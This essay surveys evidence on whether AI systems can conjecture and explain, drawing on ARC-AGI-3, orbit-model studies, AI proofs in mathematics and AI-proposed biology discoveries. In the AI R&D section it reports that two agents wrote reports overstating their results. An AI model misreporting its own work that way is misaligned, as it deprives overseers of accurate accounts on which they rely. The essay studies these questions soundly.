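ARC Prize says that the result doesn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed goals and deterministic rules. If an action turns the bucket once, it will do so every time under the same conditions, so a single failed prediction refutes a theory. In a laboratory, a failed prediction might only mean that the equipment is faulty. The designers also guarantee that each level has a solution, and they build the games from notions that every player already has, so winning doesn't require an idea as new as Einstein's equivalence principle.

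Still, a rule like "the direction of the bucket decides which side of the picture gets the paint" explains why the picture changes and what would happen if the bucket faced the other way. Deutsch credits children and prehistoric people with small explanations of this kind. If such explanations are enough, Astra's result counts against the claim that AI systems lack the ability to conjecture and explain.

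### A model that predicted orbits without a law of gravity

A well-known experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict the planets' orbits also learns why they move as they do. Kepler predicted orbits from the fact that they are ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides.

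The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. The model was the same kind of neural network as a language model, but its tokens stood for coordinates instead of words. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

They then tested how the model learned something new. A model that has learned Newton's theory should need only a few examples to learn other quantities that follow from it. The researchers created 100 small sets of examples. In each set, the right answer depended in a simple way on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set and looked at its answers for other orbits. A single copy often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar answers for orbits in very different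 states.

The team also trained the model to predict the force of gravity itself, which is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. It then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so the distance didn't matter at all. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

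A program that searches for formulas will find something odd in any set of bad predictions, so the strange formulas don't show that the model contains five laws of gravity. It is safer to conclude that the model had no single law it could apply to a new task. The results were just as poor when Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, so the failure isn't explained simply by how little an orbit reveals about the mass of a small planet.

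The researchers found a likely reason in the board game Othello. Models trained on records of games almost always predicted legal moves, but often got the board wrong when trained to reconstruct it. The wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones. So the models had learned little more about the board than they needed for their predictions.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

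In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The model started training with no information about which bins were close together and never fully learned it, so it lacked the accurate representation of space it needed to find a law about distance.

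Liu and colleagues therefore gave a similar model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. When this model was given the last 100 positions, it took Kepler's approach, and its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, it took Newton's approach, and encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

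The second result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which in these simulations is the force per unit of mass. A model that sees only the last two positions already has everything in this formula except a. To predict well, it more or less has to calculate the force. The researchers also chose two positions because they knew that Newton's theory needs no more than that, so they supplied an important part of the discovery themselves.

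The comparison is still useful because the version with the long memory, which learned Kepler's ellipses, made better predictions. An examiner who judged the two versions by their predictions would have chosen that one.

### Do reasoning models have the same problem?

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that he and his colleagues asked only whether AI models had made the step from Kepler to Newton so far. They did not claim that AI can never make it. Unlike a reasoning model, their orbit model couldn't write down a possible law, calculate what follows from it, and reject it if the numbers are wrong.

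The researchers ran a small test of three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet relative to its sun, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were. The test covered five solar systems, and most of the predictions were poor.

The task is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. In the paper's example, the outcome is 0.0000290767 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The square of the planet's distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728.26, and multiplying this by the outcome gives 0.02118. Another of the known points gives 0.02119. So the outcome is about 0.0212 divided by the square of the distance, which gives each missing value. At the last position, for example, it should be about 0.0000323.

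All three models had certainly read about Newton's law, so they didn't need to invent anything. They failed to recognise that a law they knew applied, which is a failure of selective abduction. But these models were already old by late 2026, and Astra's performance in the games suggests that this weakness doesn't affect reasoning models in general. A newer model could pass this test just by remembering Newton's law, so an examiner who wants to test more than memory has to change the law.

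### Altered laws of physics

NewtonBench, a benchmark that Tianshi Zheng and colleagues released in October 2025, tests whether a model can discover altered versions of familiar physical laws. For instance, gravity might weaken with a power of the distance other than the square. The benchmark contains 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. In each, the model chooses experiments, gets measurements from a simulation and has to find the formula. In the harder tasks, it can observe the law only through its effects on a larger system.

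The leading models of 2025 found many of the simpler laws, but did much worse when the systems were more complicated or the measurements were even slightly noisy. Letting the stronger models run code sometimes made them worse, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

NewtonBench is a good test of whether a model can discover a law instead of remembering one. It doesn't test explanation, because the right answer is a formula, like Kepler's third law, which BACON rediscovered. If gravity in the simulation weakens with the cube of the distance, the only reason is that a programmer chose that exponent. The harder tasks come closer to testing explanation, since the model has to use a hidden law to account for the behavior of a whole system.

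### Zenil's test of compression

Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, distrusts tests like ARC-AGI because they reward a machine for behaving like a person. In the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a test his team published in *Nature Communications*. The test measures whether a system can compress observations into a short rule and use the rule to predict. Zenil thinks the history of science is a history of compression, a view close to Schmidhuber's.

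As the team made the problems more complex, the models soon did badly, even when the harder problems were of the same type as the easier ones. Zenil infers that the models were patching together things they had seen before. He says that newer versions did worse than older ones, and suspects that developers had trained them to do well on tests of human-like intelligence. This decline is the opposite of the trend on ARC-AGI-3, but the interview appeared in June 2026, three months before Astra's release, so it doesn't show how Astra would do.

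Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of explanation. Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The shortest rule is to keep doubling, which makes the next number 32. But these are also the most pieces you can cut a disc into by joining 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points on its edge with straight lines, and with six points the most is 31. You can't tell from the sequence alone which rule produced it. Someone who knows that the numbers count pieces of a disc can find the next one by drawing the lines, but a test of bare sequences leaves out what the numbers describe, which is what an explanation would be about.

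ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring explanation than these other tests, because a player with a wrong explanation can win an early level but tends to fail when the next one is different. The number of actions a player takes is only an indirect sign of whether its explanation is right. After each game, the examiner could change one rule, tell the player which one, and ask it to predict what several moves would do before it makes any of them. To answer without guessing, the player would need to have worked out how the game functions, not just which moves win.

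## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

An open problem in mathematics has two advantages as a test. A model can't have read the answer, because nobody has found it yet, and a computer can check a proof line by line. With rediscovery tests, it is hard to keep the answer out of the training data, and expert ratings can't establish that an idea is right.

But a problem that looks open may already have been solved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Paul Erdős's problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier. This is less likely with a famous problem, since specialists would have noticed a solution. Even a new solution may use an old method. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes cases ranging from a model that reproduces a published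 proof to one that recombines known techniques in a way that amounts to real research.

### Posing, refuting, proving and building theories

Mathematicians do several kinds of work, and an AI system could be good at one and bad at another. Pierre de Fermat conjectured that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. Leonhard Euler found a counterexample at n = 5, where the number is 4,294,967,297, which equals 641 × 6,700,417. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois built a theory of the symmetries among an equation's solutions and showed that they determine whether such a formula exists.

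Abel's theorem establishes that there is no general formula for solving fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots. Galois's theory explains why, and it also determines which individual equations can be solved this way, such as x⁵ − 2 = 0, and which can't, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. Building a theory is therefore the closest of these activities to explanation. But proving a theorem usually involves small conjectures too, because a mathematician guesses an intermediate step, finds that it's false, and guesses again.

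### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map calculates the coordinates of a new point from those of a given point, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Wherever this number isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so one can undo it locally. The Jacobian conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

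In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that the company's model Claude Fable had found. A person prompted the question. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with that. The map sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

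u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To check it, one first works out the determinant. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, which leaves −2. Then one needs two points that go to the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term with x or y in it vanishes. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

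u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) goes there as well. A map that sends three points to the same place has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions and therefore in all higher ones, though it is still open in two.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why brute force was unlikely to find this map. The determinant could have had degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients. All but one must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. (The post prints 1,299, but its formula gives 1,329.) A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have 360 to adjust. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps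 to try.

This rules out a blind search. A search among maps with some special structure could be much smaller, but somebody has to guess the structure. Mathematicians found a suitable one within days. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. This is why the map sends three points to the same place. If the linear polynomial's root differs from the quadratic's roots, then after a small change to the pair you can still tell which root of the cubic came from the linear polynomial, so the map can be undone locally.

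The remaining step is to choose a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary space. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and only one works. Tao verifies this by calculation but admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

The three formulas refute the conjecture without explaining why it fails, much as the Saros cycle predicts eclipses without explaining them. The account in terms of cubics explains most of the reason the conjecture fails, and we can use it to ask what would change with a different slice. We can't tell from the map alone whether Fable found it because it had this structure in mind or through some other restriction that happened to work.

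### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each inner point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. A finer grid can give more. Because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, each inner point of a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 spacings. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives about 8n pairs. Larger numbers can give larger multiples of n, but the multiple grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

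An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Because the conjecture is about all large n, the model had to find an infinite family of arrangements, rather than a single counterexample, and prove that they keep exceeding the limit.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan judged the disproof a conceptual advance built on existing ideas. That seems compatible with creativity in Boden's first sense, an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas. A lot of good mathematics by people also builds on existing ideas. Erdős's grids, for example, rely on much older work on sums of two squares. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

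### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, contains information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians extend it to values of s for which the sum does not converge. Bernhard Riemann guessed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the extended function equals zero only where s has real part 1/2. If no zero has a real part above θ, the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^θ. If Riemann's guess, now called the Riemann hypothesis, is true, then θ = 1/2 and the error for x = 10¹⁶ is at most roughly 10⁸.

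On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a partial result, a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the example to around 10¹⁴. Nobody had previously proved such a limit for any θ below 1. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) collected opinions of the proof's originality. One commentator's assessment was "nothing much", and the proof's text describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

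On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that four computer checks of the whole proof found no errors.

Alpöge chose the problem and the general direction. By Alpöge's account, the plan was to combine two different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and Alpöge identified the corresponding situation for the real problem. The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov used multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats, which has no obvious equivalent among whole numbers. The idea of imitating it by chaining together a known construction, called a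 theta lift, came from the simpler setting. Claude proposed the length of the chain, √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such surprises, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's admission that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

So a person guessed where to look, and Claude made many of the guesses needed to get there, including some that an expert on the problem didn't expect. The only source for this is one participant, who works for Claude's developer. The records of the conversations would be better evidence of who thought of what.

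The choice of problem also matters. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that one could previously ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That doubt is harder to raise about the Riemann hypothesis, which people had often named in advance as a warning sign of very powerful AI.

### How many problems AI has solved

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year.

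The counts don't support the common complaint that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which may require less insight than proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 problems, Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples, or 21%.

Successes alone can't show how often a model fails. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a rate of 9%. It describes only 63% of those results as full solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their set of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty, and five models each had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none.

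OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model for most of its results and didn't require every proof to be in Lean, which may help explain the gap between 9% and 3%. Bloom also chose from problems that had remained unsolved after months of attempts with AI. The budgets don't obviously explain the gap, since Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI spent $100 to $1,000 on each result.

These figures don't measure how good the ideas were. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that AI has probably sped up mathematics but that the value of the extra work is difficult to quantify. A list of much-discussed problems is a reasonable place to look for valuable results, though a famous problem may not lead to further mathematics.

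### Is solving only a proxy for understanding?

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but write that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They say that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and they fear that mass-producing answers will break this connection.

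If they are right, there should be correct proofs that nobody can explain. The Riemann proof was one, at least at first. Lean's community certified it the day after its release, while Rubinstein was still writing a guide for human readers. The guide's 22 November version runs to 265 pages and reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) says that AI solutions are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, although they may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas". Human discoveries can also fail to spread. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which has had less influence than one would hope because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully.

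The Jacobian counterexample suggests the opposite, since it led to an explanation within days. It fits on three lines, but longer proofs may only take more time to explain. By 25 November, one version of the Riemann proof had 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could use the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results for new purposes once they understood them. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), adds that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

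The medallists seem right that a solution no longer guarantees understanding. But they are writing about people's understanding, and a proof that confuses its readers might still be clear to the system that wrote it. If a system produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an examiner could test its understanding with a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. The function shares an important symmetry with the zeta function, but some of its zeros are not where the Riemann hypothesis would put them. Any proof of the hypothesis must therefore use something that this function lacks. A system that understands its own proof should be able to identify which step fails for this function and explain why.

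### Conjectures that AI systems pose

People posed all the problems described so far, but programs have produced conjectures since the 1980s. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti searched for inequalities that held for every graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them) in its collection. It kept an inequality only if it improved on the program's earlier conjectures for at least one graph. Graffiti conjectured that the average distance between two points of a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Fan Chung proved this in 1988.

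The Ramanujan Machine, which a group at the Technion in Israel built, searches for formulas whose digits match those of a known constant. One of its formulas is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …)))

Stopping at the 6 gives 2.71875, while e is 2.71828…. The program matches the digits but doesn't show why the formula should hold, so somebody else has to explain the regularity. Its designers also chose the form of the formulas, as Graffiti's designer did with inequalities, and Popper predicted that an induction machine would be limited in this way.

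The mathematician Yang-Hui He has proposed a stricter standard, the Birch test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. A conjecture passes if an AI system produced it without human guidance, it is precise enough for mathematicians to understand, and it is interesting enough for them to work on.

The best-known near miss is a pattern called murmurations. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues had trained programs to classify elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. While investigating why the programs worked so well, they averaged certain numbers over many curves and saw waves that reminded them of flocking starlings. Number theorists found the pattern interesting enough to study, and Nina Zubrilina proved a version of it. But people chose what to plot and noticed the waves, so the discovery doesn't meet the test's requirement of no human guidance. Nothing had passed the test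 when He wrote about it in 2024.

The mathematical results of 2026 add little evidence on whether the ability to conjecture and explain can be measured in AI systems. *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (Slashdot, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the company's October results. This shows that the agent can solve problems with little human help, but not that it can choose which problems to work on.

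One of the October results is further evidence that models choose their own sub-problems. It concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if a given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. A well-known approach was to define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula, but nobody had managed it. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof, which depends on two other new results from the same release, avoids that step. If the proof holds, the model found another route to an answer, which is the kind of freedom Pinker thought a creative machine would need.

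Better provers could also make the Birch test easier to apply. An examiner could discard every conjecture that a prover settles within an hour and show mathematicians only the rest. However, a conjecture can be difficult without being worth studying. For example, it is very hard to determine whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, but nobody has a reason to care about the answer.

Theory building is further from what these tests measure. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes one of its author's best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries were right. Most of the originality was in the preliminaries, and a problem that supplies the definitions leaves out that part of the work.

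### What the critics got right and wrong

The complaint that language models only remix their training text now looks much less damaging. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises his own trick in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer says the two problems "could not be farther apart" and calls the solutions deeply creative. Gupta and Pruthi's experts also recognised existing methods in new documents, but those documents presented old ideas under new names, whereas OpenAI's solutions used Sauer's idea to solve problems he hadn't connected with it.

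Felin and Holweg expected a model to side with the majority of its training texts. The unit distance result shows that this is not always true, since the model disproved a conjecture that many mathematicians believed. The result also counts against Collins and Thorne's prediction that a system trained on published text would reject every radical idea, at least in subjects where a proof can settle a question regardless of opinion.

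Gowers suspected that models lack a sense of which directions are worth trying. This is hard to reconcile with the October results, which each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, far too little to try every direction. His test was a proof as surprising as the solution of the cap-set problem. Calegari's reaction suggests that the October result on the zeta function might qualify, but the theorem could be surprising without its proof being surprising.

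These results don't refute Sutton's view, which applies only to models trained purely on examples. The 58% of the October results that came without a complete Lean proof are more interesting. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 results and repaired 14. If nearly all of the unchecked proofs are correct, the model must be fairly good at judging its own arguments, but four days was too short to find out.

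These results do little to challenge Zahavy's claim. He expected models to master deduction, but thinks they can't get from observations to axioms. In all these problems, mathematicians had already fixed the axioms, which is also why Collins could accept the results. Claude's chain of √X theta lifts was a good guess about how to prove a statement, whereas Einstein had to guess what the world was like.

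## Hypotheses tested by experiment, and who chose the problem

Unlike a proof checker, a laboratory experiment can test a guess about the world. Since 2025, several AI systems have proposed hypotheses that people then tested on cells, and others have run experiments on AI models. The results are better evidence than anyone's opinion of an untested idea. But people took part in all of this work, usually by choosing the question, so an examiner has to find out which part the system did.

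### How a piece of viral cargo changes species

In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a system of several agents based on the company's Gemini model. The agents generate, criticise and compare ideas and refine the best, while a supervising agent coordinates the work (Thakur, 2026, *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*). Researchers set the objective and decide which proposals to test.

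José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the system a question that his group had already answered in work it had not yet published. The group studies phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, a shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which species the phage can infect. Some pieces of bacterial DNA spread by using parts of phages. Most take both capsids and tails, but one family, called cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids and takes only the tails. The question was why nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in very different species of bacteria.

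The group had found that infected cells release cf-PICI capsids without tails. Outside the cell, these capsids can join onto tails from phages that infect other species. The hybrid particle then injects its DNA into whichever species the tail fits.

The system received about a page of background, two earlier papers, and the question of why cf-PICIs, but not similar elements, occur in several species. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that the capsids interact with tails from a broad range of phages. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this matched the researchers' unpublished result. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it didn't. He also said that the other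 four hypotheses made sense, and that his laboratory had started work on one it had never considered.

The matching hypothesis is an explanation as well as a prediction. It implies that a capsid with a different tail will enter a different species, and that an element that can't use foreign tails should stay in its current species.

However, the earlier papers already contained much of the answer. One, from 2023, states in its title that the family "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". Penadés told New Scientist, in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025), that "everything was already published, but in different bits". The missing part was where the tails could come from. In 2023 the group thought that a cf-PICI could take them only from phages infecting the same cell. The magazine suggests that the system may have found the missing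 part because it overlooked this apparent limitation, which had held the researchers back.

The wording of the question probably helped too. The question was what sets cf-PICIs apart from similar elements, and the background included the fact that they steal only tails. Anyone who also knows that tails determine the host species is close to the answer. The question's writers already knew the answer, which makes it hard to word a question neutrally.

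This looks like a real conjecture, but a fairly small one, which combined facts that somebody else had already put side by side. The system ranked it first of the five, which would happen by chance one time in five. Comparing two days of computing with years of research is a poor measure of how hard the guess was, because much of that time presumably went into experiments. A more informative test would be to give the same page to a dozen microbiologists who hadn't heard of the result and count how many thought of foreign tails.

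### Robin and a drug for macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, designed a system called Robin to take on more of the research cycle. Its developers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina. A layer of cells behind the retina takes up and breaks down debris. Robin searched the literature and proposed treating the disease by making these cells take up more debris.

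Robin then proposed drugs, people tested some of them on cells, and Robin analysed the data. One promising compound was Y-27632, which blocks a group of enzymes called ROCK. According to Thakur, Robin next recommended measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with Y-27632. One of them was *ABCA1*, the gene for a protein that moves fats out of cells. Robin then picked two more candidates, including ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil made the cells take up more debris and also increased *ABCA1* activity.

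Unlike the bare statement that a drug treats a disease, Robin's proposal comes with a reason. The reason has several links, and the experiments support them unequally:

- Blocking ROCK makes the cells take up more debris. The experiments on cells tested this directly.
- Taking up more debris slows the disease. A dish of cells can't show that.
- The change in *ABCA1* is part of how the drug works. The two happened together, which Thakur calls a clue rather than proof.

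The obvious test of the last link is to switch off *ABCA1* and see whether ripasudil still has its effect. This is like asking what would happen to eclipses if the Moon's orbit weren't tilted.

The idea was fairly close to existing work, because researchers had already studied ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. FutureHouse says nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form. *Nature* published the paper on Robin in May 2026, but no clinical trial of ripasudil for dry macular degeneration seems to have reported results, and no outside laboratory seems to have published a replication.

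Robin's request for the gene measurements is probably the most interesting thing it did. It already had a drug that worked in the dish, and a system designed only to find drugs could have moved on to the next candidate. By contrast, the AI co-scientist's leukaemia results, which *Nature* published in the same month, included a compound called KIRA6 that was most active against one line of leukaemia cells and less active against two others. That may turn out to be useful, but nobody yet knows why the cells respond differently, so the result is closer to a good data point than to an explanation.

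### A repeating pattern that nobody can explain yet

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as the first result of a biology group and laboratory the company set up that spring.

The group gave Claude one research brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 gene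 families that might work with them, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

The result Anthropic announced came from a side investigation. While reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting this, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked similar, and searched for earlier papers. Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase that was already known, a partner gene, and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

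Anthropic's scientists then showed that cells copy the row of repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. The repeats probably do something, though nobody knows what. Earlier measurements of one phage, taken a quarter of an hour after it infected cells, show that the short RNAs accounted for up to 8% of all the RNA it produced. The scientists haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

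ART has been reported but not yet explained, as CRISPR was in 1987, when Japanese researchers reported its odd repeats. Eighteen years later, in 2005, several groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of phages, and proposed that bacteria use them to recognise viruses that have attacked before. An experiment confirmed this in 2007.

Biologists made much the same criticism. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which one of them says that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results don't show gene editing or how the mechanism works. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more positive and called the work "genuinely intriguing".

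The critics are right that Claude didn't explain anything. But it did notice a surprising fact, which is how an inquiry starts in Peirce's account. It had not been told to look for repeats. They presumably stood out because it had learned about CRISPR, and a biologist would have noticed them for the same reason.

People contributed more than the word "autonomously" suggests. They chose the enzyme family, a promising place to look because bacteria often use these enzymes against viruses. They also picked ART from the 19 reports and did the laboratory work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who says that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic says that the same team also trains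 Claude in biology, so some of their expertise may have reached the model before anyone wrote the brief.

It is also unclear whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished doctoral work describes essentially the same patterns. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from them, which the company denies. Recul reports that Rodríguez Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that a lot of earlier knowledge and human direction went into the search.

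If Mestre had the result first and none of his work reached Claude, Anthropic loses priority, but the evidence about Claude is as good as before because the finding was still new to the system, in Boden's terms. If his drafts did reach the model, through training or otherwise, the finding is very weak evidence. Only Anthropic can check this properly, by searching the training data for his work and publishing the brief and the agents' logs. Mestre's manuscript would also have to become public before anyone could compare the two findings.

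### When the experiments are on AI itself

AI research is convenient for such tests because an agent can run the experiments without a laboratory, by writing code, training a model and measuring the result. Three studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how well agents do this.

In October, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* on a task that resembles a rediscovery test. Human researchers had recently invented a better way of training models. Agents that hadn't seen this method had to invent one as good, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. If the starting method scores b, the human method h and the agent's method m, then the agent's share of the human gain is

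(m − b) / (h − b)

For example, if the starting method scored 40 and the human method scored 60, an agent that scored 43 would have achieved 15% of the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results.

Two newer models already knew of the human method, so the task no longer tested whether they could discover it. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. This suggests that part of the difficulty is in making the idea work, and the older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, may have failed partly for that reason. Describing the human method to the older models and running the test again would help show how much of the gap was due to not knowing the idea.

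Epoch AI also set the agents a higher standard than it seems, because it compared them with a method that had succeeded rather than with a typical attempt. Many other researchers have presumably tried to improve the same kind of training and achieved nothing worth publishing. A result of 15% is poor next to the best human idea, but nobody knows what an average researcher would have achieved with the same budget.

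In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects, so the answers weren't in the training data. The questions also left the agents more freedom than a single score does. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results.

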